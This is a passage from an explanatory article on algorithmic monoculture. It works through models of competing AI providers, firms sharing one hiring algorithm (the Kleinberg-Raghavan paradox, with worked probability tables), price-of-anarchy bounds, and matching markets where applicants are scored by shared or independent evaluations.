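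In this experiment, adding platforms increased variety and welfare, but welfare never reached the highest level the available models could have provided. In theory, an extra platform can also do harm, for example by starting a cycle of switching or by prompting platforms to adopt weaker models to avoid direct competition. If no existing platform changes its model when the newcomer arrives, users cannot end up worse off, because they keep every option they had.

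Wei and colleagues also trained new models to enter the market. When they trained one directly to win users from the existing models, it displaced the leader and raised both welfare and variety. They also tried a simpler method, retraining the model on images preferred by users it could win over. This produced a model similar to the existing leader, and welfare fell.

Commercial language models have converged in the user ratings that Raman and colleagues analysed. The gap between the top model and the tenth-ranked one shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Yet in 29 of 104 combinations of developer and skill, the developer was either better at the skill than its overall strength would predict in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. These specialisms grew at first but have since been shrinking.

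### Learning from one's own customers

In the simple model, no provider collects new data, but a real company learns mostly from its users. If one rash app becomes known for catching serious cases, it will receive more photographs of them while its rivals receive fewer, and it will get better at recognising them.

This feedback encourages variety. Einav and Rosenfeld cite earlier studies of competitors that specialise because users' choices determine what data each one gets. But competitors can specialise too much, a problem that *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) examines in a market where users choose among several learning providers. An app trained only on its own customers' rashes may fail badly when someone else tries it.

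In Einav and Rosenfeld's method, a provider must also know how many of its rivals are right about each case in its training data. It could estimate this by testing their products, but Einav and Rosenfeld acknowledge that firms may keep their models private. Without that information, providers that only maximise accuracy have little reason to make different predictions from their rivals.

### What prices change

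The simple model has no prices, so a provider that gives the same answer as its rivals still gets an equal share of the users. If providers could charge separately for each kind of case, that share might be worth nothing, because providers selling an identical answer would undercut one another until none made a profit. A provider that offered the less common answer could charge for it, so even a very small minority would be worth serving.

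Users would gain accuracy this way but might pay a lot for it. Raghavan, like many economists, leaves payments between buyers and sellers out of social welfare, so a high price does not count as a loss, even though it would matter to the patient who had to pay it.

Most companies also sell one product at one price. An app that assesses photographs of rashes doesn't charge more for difficult ones, and two apps that agree on nearly all photographs will look much the same to a buyer. Price competition therefore gives a provider a reason to make its product distinctive as a whole, but this incentive is weaker than it would be if the provider priced each answer separately.

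Price competition can even reduce the fine-tuning that makes products differ. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models companies that fine-tune the same supplier's foundation model. In this setting, stronger price competition lowers what customers pay, but the companies also buy less fine-tuning and product quality falls. Competition on quality always raises the supplier's profit, while competition on price can lower it.

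Prices also don't ensure that customers reach the best provider. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) studies companies that choose how much computing to use for each answer. Competition can lead them to use a socially inefficient amount. Even perfectly rational users may not choose the provider that would add most to social welfare, because another offers them better value for the price.

Data on actual demand suggest that buyers do not treat language models as identical goods. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that the most capable model at each price did not dominate demand, though it would if buyers saw the models as identical. Anthropic's Sonnet models, for example, seemed to replace one another but not models from other companies. It remained unclear whether people who use a developer's own service directly behave the same way.

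### When competition produces variety

In Hotelling's model, two shops end up side by side because their prices are fixed and every customer buys from one of them, however far the walk. Each shop can therefore move toward its rival without losing the customers behind it. The shops have a reason to stay apart if distant customers would rather not buy at all, or if the shops can set prices, since being close together invites a price war. Similarly, providers make the same predictions when a share of the common market is worth more to each of them than having a smaller group to itself.

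The trade-off is different for tasks with many acceptable answers, because a provider can differ from its rivals without being wrong. Raghavan models producers who use generative AI to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. Suppose two producers each choose between a popular kind of content worth 3 and a less popular kind worth 2, and split the value if they choose the same kind. A producer with no competitor would always make the popular kind, but when the two compete, each makes it with probability 0.8. The total value to consumers would be highest, on average, if each made it with probability 0.6.

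Raghavan proved that this pattern holds generally in the model. More competitors, or a larger penalty for overlap, produce more variety, but never more than would be best for society. A producer who switches to the popular kind considers its own gain and ignores the loss to its rivals.

He tested the idea with Scattergories, a word game in which players name something in a given category that starts with a given letter, and duplicate answers lose value. The players were copies of six small language models released in 2024. Each player could adjust its model's temperature, which controls how random the output is. As the number of players grew, they generally chose higher temperatures, which produced more invalid answers but fewer duplicates.

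The best model also changed with the number of players, so testing each model alone would not have shown which did best in larger games. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%. Phi-3.5 did better in larger games because it could produce many different valid answers, while Llama 3.1 had few good alternatives to its first choice.

Raghavan tried ten further prompts, some of which asked for answers nobody else would think of. The models' rankings of possible answers changed much less between prompts than between models. Competitors who all use one model may therefore struggle to give different answers, even when they have good reason to.

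The incentive to differ disappears when overlap does no harm. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. If different teachers' students never see one another's work, it doesn't matter to the teachers that their problems are alike. But if some teachers publish their solutions online, students elsewhere can copy them, so every teacher has a reason to set different problems.

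## How can a more accurate shared algorithm lead to worse decisions?

Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a more accurate algorithm can leave two firms with worse hires when both use it to screen applicants. The firms compete for the same people, and each can hire only those the other has left.

### The hiring game

In the model, two firms each have one vacancy and choose from the same *n* candidates. The candidates have values *x*₁ > *x*₂ > … > *x*ₙ, which are the same for both firms, but neither firm can see them. Each firm obtains a ranking of the candidates and hires the highest-ranked one still available. The firms hire in random order, and candidates accept any offer.

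Each of the two firms can get its ranking of candidates from its own recruiters or from a vendor's algorithm. Both sources make random errors, and a ranking approaches the true order as its accuracy θ grows. The recruiters at both firms have accuracy θₕ, and the algorithm has accuracy θₐ. The two firms' recruiters make independent errors, but the vendor sends the same ranking to every client.

Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that a more accurate ranking has a better first choice on average, and that it still does at least as well as a less accurate one after someone removes a few candidates from the finished list. A firm with no competitors would therefore always use the more accurate ranking.

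### A worked example

Suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates. Candidate 1 is worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth practically nothing.

The errors in this example follow the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. A ranking that puts *d* pairs of candidates in the wrong order has probability proportional to φ^(−*d*), where φ measures accuracy and equals θ + 1. For the recruiters, φ is 2, so each additional wrong pair halves a ranking's probability.

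| Recruiters' ranking | Pairs in the wrong order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8/21 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4/21 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4/21 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2/21 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2/21 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1/21 |

The recruiters put candidate 1 first with probability 12/21, or 57%. The algorithm, with a φ of 2.2, is slightly more accurate and puts candidate 1 first 60% of the time.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that hires first gets candidate 1 with probability 4/7. With probability 2/7 it hires candidate 2 instead. The other firm then gets candidate 1 if its own recruiters placed 1 above 3, which has a probability of 16/21. With probability 1/7 the first firm hires candidate 3, and the other firm's recruiters must have placed 1 above 2, which has a probability of 14/21. The chance that one of the firms hires candidate 1 is therefore

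4/7 + (2/7 × 16/21) + (1/7 × 14/21) = 130/147, or 88.4%.

Each firm is equally likely to go first, so each has half of that chance, 44.2%.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two candidates on the same list. They miss candidate 1 only if the algorithm ranks that candidate last, which happens 12.4% of the time. The chance that one of them hires candidate 1 is 87.6%, or 43.8% for each firm.

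The same method gives the results when the firms choose differently. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring candidate 1.

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses recruiters | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so using it is a dominant strategy. Both firms adopt it, and each ends up with a 43.8% chance instead of the 44.2% it could have had.

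A firm that tested the algorithm before buying it would find no problem, because the algorithm is more accurate than the firm's recruiters and would improve its hires if it switched alone. The loss appears only after its rival has switched too. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that such losses could persist unnoticed, because no sudden failure draws attention to them.

### Why an independent ranking helps

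Sharing a ranking makes hiring decisions worse, and the algorithm's extra accuracy may not make up for it. If both firms used one list that was only as accurate as the recruiters, they would hire candidate 1 in 85.7% of cases, 2.7 percentage points less than with two independent lists. The algorithm's greater accuracy recovers only 1.8 of those points.

The harm arises when the first firm hires the wrong person, because a second firm using the same list then relies on a ranking that already contains a mistake. If that list is as accurate as the recruiters' rankings, its next name is candidate 1 in 67% of these cases. With a new ranking by other recruiters, equally accurate on average, the second firm hires candidate 1 in 73%.

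Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that needs to hire two people. The committee ranks the candidates and hires the first on its list. It can then hire the second, or meet again the next day, rank everyone again and hire the highest-ranked person who remains. Whether a second meeting helps depends on a condition they call a preference for the first position.

To state it, let π and σ be two independent rankings of the same accuracy. Write π₁ for the value of the candidate whom π places first, and π₂ for the value of the one it places second. The condition is

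E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where the part after the bar restricts the average to cases in which the rankings disagree about first place. In words, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice, even when another equally good ranking has a different first choice. In the example, when two firms' recruiters disagree about first place, each firm's first choice is candidate 1 in 43% of cases and its second choice is candidate 1 in 38%.

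The firm that hires second benefits from an independent ranking exactly when this condition holds. If its own ranking and its rival's put the same candidate first, the firm must take its second choice, which has the same average value on either ranking. If they put different candidates first, the firm gets its first choice by using its own ranking, but gets the shared ranking's second choice by using its rival's. The advantage of independence is therefore the average of π₁ − π₂ over the cases where the rankings disagree about first place.

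The theorem also needs a preference for weaker competition, which means that a firm hiring second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Let σ now be more accurate than π and τ, which are equally accurate, and let all three be independent. Write π₁(−σ₁) for the value of the best-placed candidate in π after someone has hired the first candidate in σ. The condition is

E[π₁(−σ₁)] < E[π₁(−τ₁)].

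A more accurate rival is more likely to take the best person, so the condition usually holds. In the example, a firm that uses recruiters and hires second gets candidate 1 in 31.3% of cases if its rival also used recruiters, and in 29.1% if its rival used the algorithm.

### The theorem and the point of indifference

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if both conditions hold, then for any recruiters' accuracy θₕ there is an algorithm with a higher accuracy θₐ that is a strictly dominant strategy for both firms to use, even though social welfare would be higher if both used recruiters. Social welfare here is the total value of the people the firms hire. Since the firms are alike and share this total equally on average, each would also do better if both used recruiters.

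The proof follows a firm's expected payoff as the algorithm improves. Let *f* be its payoff if both firms use the algorithm, *g* its payoff if it uses recruiters and its rival uses the algorithm, and *h* its payoff if both use recruiters. Improving the algorithm changes *f* and *g* but not *h*.

When the algorithm is only as accurate as the recruiters, *f* is less than *g*, because the preference for the first position makes an independent ranking better. When the algorithm is almost perfect, *f* is greater than *g*. Both payoffs change smoothly, so they must be equal at some accuracy in between. At that accuracy, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm is indifferent between the algorithm and its own recruiters.

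Because of the preference for weaker competition, a firm that keeps its recruiters would rather face a rival with recruiters than one with the better algorithm, so *g* is less than *h* at the point of indifference. Since *f* equals *g* there, *f* is also less than *h*, and both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm.

A slightly better algorithm raises *f* above *g* but leaves it below *h*. A firm now strictly prefers the algorithm if its rival uses it. It also prefers the algorithm if its rival uses recruiters, because the two rankings are then independent and the firm gains accuracy. Using the algorithm is therefore the dominant strategy, although the firms would do better if neither used it.

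The table follows the three payoffs in the example, as chances of hiring candidate 1.

| How often the algorithm puts candidate 1 first | Both use it (*f*) | Keep recruiters against it (*g*) | Both use recruiters (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.1%, the same as recruiters | 42.9% | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| 59.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 44.2% |
| 60.2% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 44.2% |
| 61.7% | 44.2% | 42.6% | 44.2% |
| 69.2% | 46.2% | 39.9% | 44.2% |

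In this example, the paradox occurs only if the algorithm puts candidate 1 first between 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. If the algorithm is more accurate than that, both firms do better with it than they would with recruiters. If it is less accurate than that but still more accurate than the recruiters, either only one firm uses it or each firm chooses at random between the two. The theorem guarantees that a harmful range exists for every level of recruiter accuracy, but the range may be narrow.

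### The comparison with Braess's paradox

Kleinberg and Raghavan describe their result as a form of Braess's paradox. In 1968, the German mathematician Dietrich Braess found that a new road can make everyone's journey longer.

In a common example, 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes. Each route has a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes one minute for every 100 drivers on it. The narrow stretch comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers divide equally, so each journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Engineers then link the midpoints with a road that takes almost no time to cross, so drivers can use both narrow stretches and avoid the wide ones. Everyone does this, and each narrow stretch now takes 40 minutes. The journey takes 80 minutes, but a driver who returned to an old route would need 85.

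Heidelberg University's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* also gives a travel time of 80 minutes when drivers choose their own routes, and an average of less than 65 minutes under the best possible arrangement. With these numbers, that arrangement has 500 drivers using the link and the rest keeping to the old routes, so the link is useful, but too many drivers take it when they choose for themselves.

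The same is true of the algorithm in the hiring example. The firms are most likely to hire candidate 1 when only one of them uses the algorithm, with a combined chance of 89.4%. But the firm using recruiters then has a 43.1% chance, which it can raise to 43.8% by switching to the algorithm. Switching lowers its rival's chance from 46.3% to 43.8%, a loss the switching firm has no reason to consider.

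The mechanism is different, however. The firms lose the information in the recruiters' rankings because nobody collects those rankings any more. The algorithm's ranking is just as accurate when two firms use it as when one does, whereas extra drivers slow a road.

### How the result depends on the errors

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions hold under the Mallows model for any number of candidates with any values. They advise some caution about this result because the model ignores how much the candidates differ in value. It is as likely to swap two neighbours in the ranking when one is far better as when they are almost equally good. The loss can therefore be arbitrarily large, since the gap in value can be.

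A random utility model takes these gaps into account. It scores each candidate by their value plus random noise and ranks them by score, so candidates far apart in value are less likely to change places. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions hold for three candidates if the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) or Laplacian, which has a sharper peak and produces large errors more often.

Their proof of the preference for the first position also helps explain why a used ranking is less reliable. After a firm hires the top-scoring candidate, that candidate's score is a ceiling on the scores of the remaining two, whereas a fresh ranking has no such ceiling. The better of the two is more likely to have scored above any given ceiling, so the ceiling tends to remove scores that would have put the better one ahead. With Laplacian noise, if the ceiling is below both candidates' true values,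 the order of their scores gives no information about which is better.

With more than three candidates, comparing one pair of the remaining candidates no longer determines who ranks highest among them. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case with 15 candidates and Laplacian noise in which the preference for the first position fails. A firm hiring second then does better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own. They left open whether the theorem holds for Gaussian noise with more than three candidates.

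The paradox never occurs under Plackett-Luce, another standard model, which builds a ranking through a series of weighted lotteries. Each lottery draws one of the remaining candidates with probability proportional to exp(θ*x*), where *x* is the candidate's value. Once the first candidate is gone, continuing down the old list is equivalent to holding a new lottery. An independent ranking therefore has no advantage over a shared one, and every firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

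Plackett-Luce is itself a random utility model, with noise that follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. So whether sharing an algorithm can do harm depends on the shape of the errors as well as their size. An employer would struggle to guess that shape, but Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that anyone who can simulate the candidates and the errors can check both conditions directly.

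Even with three candidates, unusual noise can make either condition fail. In one example, the candidates are worth 1.75, 0.5 and 0, and the noise is usually zero but occasionally adds or subtracts 1. A list that correctly put the best candidate first is slightly less likely than a fresh list to have the other two in the wrong order. This advantage outweighs the benefit of a fresh list when the first choice was wrong, so the shared list is better overall.

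In another example, a firm benefits from a more accurate rival. The candidates are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the noise is almost always plus or minus 1, with rare errors of 10. Greater accuracy makes the rival more likely to hire the candidate worth 2 and less likely to hire the one worth 0, but no more likely to hire the one worth 3. If the rival hires the candidate worth 2, the firm can easily tell the other two apart and gets about 3 on average. If the rival hires the candidate worth 0, the firm must choose between the candidates worth 3 and 2, and it picks the better one only about three quarters of the time, for an average of about 2.75.

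### The size of the effect

Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated small losses for ordinary cases. In one, three candidates' values come from a uniform distribution centred on zero and the noise is Gaussian. For some accuracy levels, social welfare is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm than when both use recruiters. Random hiring would produce zero welfare on average in this case, so the 4% is a share of what recruiters add to random hiring.

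Any such percentage depends on what counts as zero welfare. In the worked example, welfare is only 1% lower with the algorithm if candidates 2 and 3 are counted as worth nothing, but the same loss is 4% of the improvement over random hiring.

It matters even more when values can be negative, as they are for a worker who costs more in wages than they produce. Kleinberg and Raghavan constructed cases in which the best possible welfare is positive but welfare is negative when both firms use the algorithm. A tiny loss can be enough to change the sign. Suppose each firm in the worked example must also pay its new employee 0.44. Together they would make an average profit of 0.004 with recruiters and an average loss of 0.004 with the algorithm. A ratio between the two outcomes means little in such cases, and the general bound on the loss in Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), *Price of Anarchy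 of Algorithmic Monoculture*, applies only when values cannot be negative.

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed by computation, but did not prove in general, that the paradox can also occur with more firms. In their example, three firms choose among four candidates whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Rankings follow the Mallows model, with φ = 1.75 for recruiters and φ = 2 for the algorithm. Each firm's hire is worth about 0.551 on average if all three use the algorithm, as they rationally would, and about 0.552 if all use recruiters. Three of the four candidates get a job whatever the firms do, so random hiring would average 0.5 and perfect hiring only 0.6, which leaves little room for a large difference.

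When firms hire in a known order, their best choices between a shared algorithm and human recruiters can follow complicated patterns. Kleinberg and Raghavan computed these choices for five firms and six candidates. If the algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, the first firm always uses it. The other four firms' best choices can form any of the 16 possible combinations, depending on the accuracy levels. For instance, the second firm may do better with recruiters and the third with the algorithm.

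In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since called the performance gap modest and noted that it arises only under particular conditions.

### What the model assumes about firms

A firm in the model always hires the highest-placed candidate left on its list. A real employer might depart from the list, for example after seeing whom a rival has hired. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos proved that a firm cannot gain by doing so if the candidates are indistinguishable before anyone ranks them and the ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. An employer that already knows something about particular candidates may be able to do better by departing from its list.

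Firms in the model also hire one after another, so they never waste time pursuing the same person. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies firms that all use the same algorithm and do pursue the same people. Social welfare can be much higher when these firms take their competitors into account than when they simply follow the algorithm's recommendations. Some of the harm from a shared ranking may therefore come from firms following it too closely.

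The assumption that recruiters at different firms make independent errors matters more to the theorem, because firms give up this independence when they share an algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan consider the assumption implausible, citing research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people who speak with a non-native accent.

A modest overlap between the recruiters' errors would remove the loss in the worked example. Suppose the two firms' recruiters ranked the candidates identically in about a third of cases, because the same superficial impressions had misled them, and judged independently in the rest. The firms would then hire candidate 1 about as often with recruiters as with the algorithm. With any more overlap, they would hire better people by sharing the algorithm.

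## How large is the loss, and who bears it?

The price of anarchy is the best achievable social welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In the example with two firms and three candidates, it is only 1.02 (89.4% divided by 87.6%). Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the ratio cannot exceed 2 for any number of firms and rankings.

### Why firms keep at least half

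The proof covers any number of firms, each hiring one person. Each firm chooses one of the rankings available to it, some private and some shared with other firms. The firms then hire in random order, as in the two-firm model. The best achievable welfare is what the best combination of these rankings would produce, which may be well below the welfare from perfect hiring.

An equilibrium can be compared with the best combination for the same hiring order. When a firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, the person it would hire under the best combination is either still available or already hired by an earlier firm.

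If the people already hired account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total is also at least half of it, because they all have jobs in the equilibrium.

If the people no longer available account for less than half of the best total, those still available account for more than half. Suppose one firm alone switches to the ranking it would use under the best combination. If the person it would hire under that combination is still available, it hires that person or someone higher on the same list, who is on average at least as good. The sum of what each firm would get by switching alone is therefore more than half of the best total. In an equilibrium, no firm can gain by switching alone, so together the firms must already be getting at least that much.

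An example with ten firms and 1,024 candidates helps show why the limit of 2 cannot be lowered. One candidate is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. Each firm can use ranking A, which always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order, or ranking B, which always puts the two valuable candidates somewhere in its top ten. The firms would hire both valuable candidates if they all used B, for a total of 1.8, but if they all use A, they hire the best candidate and almost certainly miss the other, for a total of about 1. If one firm alone switched from A to B, its expected payoff would fall from 0.101 to 0.098, so no firm switches. The price of anarchy is about 1.8, and it approaches 2 in larger versions of the example.

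In this near-worst case, all ten firms share a ranking in each outcome, so the loss comes entirely from choosing the wrong shared ranking.

### Where the limit does not apply

Even if firms are guaranteed at least half of the best possible total output, the loss can be large, especially for employers whose wage bill is most of what their workers produce. Suppose a group of firms would hire people who produce 100 under the best combination of rankings, but hires people who produce 60 in equilibrium. The price of anarchy is 1.67, within the limit of 2. If wages are 70 in both cases, a profit of 30 becomes a loss of 10.

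The limit does not contradict Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples of positive welfare turning negative, because those examples rely on candidates with negative value. The proof assumes there are no such candidates, since bad hires could otherwise cancel the value of the good hires counted in the proof.

The proof also requires that a person higher on a list be at least as good on average as the one the firm would have hired. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues ensure this with a condition they call stochastic consistency. If the places of all candidates but two are fixed, the ranking must be at least as likely to put the better of the two in the higher remaining place as in the lower one. The Mallows model meets this condition, as do rankings by value plus independent Gaussian or Laplacian noise.

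Without the condition, firms can lose much more than half. Suppose three firms hire in random order from candidates worth 6, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. A shared ranking puts the candidate worth 3 first, followed by the two worth 0. Each firm also has a private ranking that starts with the candidates worth 1, 2 and 6, in that order. If all three firms use their private rankings, they hire those three candidates, for a total of 9. If all use the shared ranking, the total is 3. Yet whatever its rivals choose, each firm does at least as well on average with the shared ranking, and strictly better if the values 1, 2 and 6 are lowered very slightly. In examples of this kind, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of firms.

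No employer would use rankings this perverse, but a biased ranking can violate the condition more mildly, for instance by regularly placing members of one group below weaker candidates. If the correct order of any two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is about 2.6 for δ = 0.2 and 5 for δ = 0.5.

### A market with many firms

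Firms in these models can choose their rankings. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) compares two markets without that choice. In one, every firm uses the same algorithm, and in the other, each firm evaluates applicants independently. Applicants' preferences differ at random, and there are more applicants than jobs.

An applicant has a true value *v*, but a firm sees only a score, *v* + *X*, where *X* is a random error. For a given applicant, *X* is the same at every firm if the firms share an algorithm, but each firm has its own *X* if they evaluate applicants independently.

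The market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they have. This works as if each firm made offers to everyone above a cutoff score and each applicant accepted their favourite offer. The cutoff is at the level that fills all the jobs, and it is the same at every firm because the firms are alike. If the cutoff is *P* and there are *m* firms, an applicant gets a job when

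*v* + *X* > *P* with a shared algorithm, or

*v* + max(*X*₁, …, *X*ₘ) > *P* with independent evaluations.

Independent evaluations give applicants more chances of a high score than a shared algorithm does, so the cutoff must be higher. Because both markets have the same number of jobs, a shared algorithm changes which applicants go without one but not how many.

In one market that Peng and Garg simulated, there are jobs for half the applicants. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and errors evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The two formulas give these chances of getting a job:

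| Applicant's true value | Shared algorithm | 5 independent firms | 25 independent firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 62% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 29% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 0% |

With the shared algorithm, the average hire is worth 0.67, however many firms there are. With independent evaluations, the average is 0.73 for five firms and almost 0.75 for 25. Perfect hiring would give 0.75 and random hiring 0.5, so the shared algorithm achieves two thirds of the possible improvement over random hiring, while 25 independent firms achieve nearly all of it.

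The independent firms do this well without exchanging information, because an applicant needs only one firm to score them highly. If two applicants have values of 0.7 and 0.6, a shared algorithm gives the weaker one the higher score about 40% of the time. With 25 independent scores each, both applicants will almost certainly get at least one score with an error close to the maximum of 0.5, so the weaker applicant's best score beats the stronger one's only about 3% of the time.

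Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms grows, independent evaluations select only the best applicants, if very large errors are rare enough. This condition holds for Gaussian errors and for any error with a fixed maximum. With enough firms, independent evaluations can produce better hires than the shared algorithm even when they are much noisier.

The result reverses if very large errors are more common. Peng and Garg (2024) proved in *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* that with such long-tailed errors, selection by independent evaluations becomes random as the number of firms grows. An applicant's best score then depends mostly on whether some firm wildly overrated them. Averaging the scores would remove much of this luck, but hiring on the best score does not. A shared algorithm would be better for these firms, because it gives each applicant only one chance of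 a lucky error.

### What applicants gain and lose

With a shared algorithm, anyone above the cutoff at one firm is above it at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. With independent evaluations, many people have to accept a firm they like less. In the market with 25 firms, half of all applicants get their first choice under the shared algorithm, but only 14% do under independent evaluations.

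Weaker applicants gain most from sharing. Those with values below about 0.49 are more likely to get a job with the shared algorithm than with 25 independent firms, and any job they get under the shared algorithm is at their favourite firm.

Strong applicants face a trade-off. A person with a value of 0.9 has a 90% chance of getting their first-choice job under the shared algorithm and a 10% chance of getting no job. With 25 independent firms, the same person is almost certain to find work but has only a 44% chance of getting their first choice. Which is better depends on how much they fear unemployment.

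Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the successful applicants may also be able to bargain for higher pay, since every firm wants to hire them. But they note that most recent research on competing offers concerns people who already have jobs, so it is unclear how much unemployed applicants would benefit.

These gains may not reach all groups equally. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) found that more correlated evaluations improve outcomes for applicants overall, even with few employers. But if evaluations are more correlated for one group than another, inequality between the groups may increase. Peng and Garg cite a related finding that the group with less correlated evaluations is more likely to find places.

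### The advantage of applying widely

In the model so far, every applicant applies to every firm. If people instead apply only to their few favourite firms, those who send more applications have an advantage under independent evaluations, because each application is another chance at a lucky score. Under a shared algorithm, an applicant gets the same score on every application.

When firms evaluate applicants independently, the number of applications a person sends can outweigh a large gap in ability. Suppose people in the market with 25 firms send anywhere from one to 25 applications, with every number equally common. Under independent evaluations, an applicant with a value of 0.5 who applies to every firm has a 95% chance of getting a job, while one with a value of 0.7 who applies to only one has a 31% chance. Under the shared algorithm, their chances are 50% and 70%, however many applications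 they send.

This matters especially where applications cost money. Peng and Garg cite figures from the Common App, a form that many American colleges accept. Applicants who submitted 15 or more applications in 2021–2022 were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

Unequal numbers of applications also hurt firms that evaluate independently, because persistent applicants displace better ones. In the example, the average value of their hires drops from almost 0.75 to 0.73. This is still better than the 0.67 they would get with the shared algorithm, but the advantage is smaller.

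### How much independence is realistic?

Peng and Garg also tested their predictions with machine-learning models, whose errors are not fully independent. They treated people in Texas survey records as applicants and counted those with incomes above $50,000 as the ones firms wanted. Each of five firms had 1,000 jobs and ranked applicants with a simple model that used two of ten available facts about each person. In 47 of 50 comparisons, the firms chose better applicants when they used different models than when they all shared any one of those models. In all 50, applicants got jobs they liked better when the firms shared a model.

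With Californian records, different models beat the average shared model in 44 of 50 comparisons, but beat every shared model in only 19. Peng and Garg suggest that the errors may not have met their condition on large errors. Income is also a poor stand-in for ability, and models that each use only two facts may differ more than commercial products trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a setting closer to current practice, in which language models evaluate applicants. Among the markets where firms used language models, firms did worst when they all used the same one.

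A shared algorithm can preserve the information that separate evaluations would have found. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates, a shared score that averaged every firm's independent estimate produced the best hires. Independent evaluations were nearly as good, and an ordinary shared algorithm was somewhat worse. But someone would still have to pay for the separate estimates behind the average.

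Hedden and Raghavan also argue that firms free to choose would not tolerate a very bad monoculture. In the market above, a tenth of the applicants with a value of 0.9 have no job under the shared algorithm, so a firm could gain by finding them with its own evaluation. They cite the limit of 2 as support, but Robert Kleinberg and colleagues proved that limit only for markets where candidates accept any offer, and left open how large the price of anarchy is in Peng and Garg's market.

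A shared algorithm may still harm the people it rejects even if the number of jobs is fixed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which examines data from real applicants, warns that some of them may be shut out of the labour market.

### Using a shared score strategically

A stable matching leaves no job unfilled, but real firms have limited time for interviews and may waste it pursuing the same people. Baek, Bastani and Chen model this waste in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*. In their model, all firms see the same score for each applicant, which is the probability of passing an interview. Firms choose whom to interview, make offers to everyone who passes, and try to hire as many people as possible. An applicant with several offers picks one at random.

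Suppose two firms can each interview 20% of the applicants, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and anyone who would pass one firm's interview would also pass the other's. If both firms interview the top 20%, they hire 18% of all applicants between them. If they instead divide up the applicants who score above 0.6, they hire 32%.

Dividing the applicants this way is an equilibrium, so the firms do not need an agreement to do it. A firm that interviews someone its rival also interviews hires that person at most half the time, because the applicant may choose the rival. A firm that interviews someone with a score above 0.6 whom its rival ignores makes a hire more than 60% of the time. In this case, a central planner could not do better.

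When the firms can interview more applicants, they start to compete for the best ones again. If each can interview 35% of applicants, both interview those with scores above about 0.87, and neither interviews anyone below about 0.43. Together they hire 41% of applicants, compared with 29% if both interview the highest-scoring applicants and 46% under a central planner.

Strategic hiring helps most when there are many firms with few interviews each. As the number of interviews shrinks, the ratio of hires under strategic hiring to hires under simple top-down selection approaches the number of firms. Baek and colleagues also calculated the price of anarchy for many cases with evenly spread scores, and it was always below 1.15.

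However, a firm can behave this way only if it knows how many rivals are interviewing each applicant, and it can learn little about this from its own records. Suppose interviews lead to a hire 10% of the time in one group of applicants and 15% in another. A firm would need to interview 162 people from each group to identify the better one with 90% confidence, and its rivals would have to keep their choices unchanged in the meantime. Baek and colleagues therefore suggest that hiring platforms tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant.

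Strategic hiring recovers only the loss from wasted interviews. The model assumes that scores are correct probabilities, so it cannot show whether firms would also find the good applicants whom a shared algorithm underrates. It also allows only one round of interviews, although a real employer that failed to fill a job could try again.

### Who gains and who loses

| Model | Comparison | Employers | Applicants |
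|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Raghavan | Both firms use a better algorithm instead of their recruiters | Lose slightly if it is only a little better, gain if it is much better | The same number get jobs |
| Robert Kleinberg and colleagues | Firms choose their own rankings instead of the best combination | Lose at most half the total value, if the conditions hold | The same number get jobs |
| Peng and Garg, very large errors rare | Many firms share an algorithm instead of evaluating independently | Lose, because they hire weaker applicants | Weaker applicants gain; strong ones risk having no job but get their first choice if hired |
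| Peng and Garg, very large errors common | The same | Gain, because independent hiring becomes random | Strong applicants are more likely to get a job, weaker ones less |
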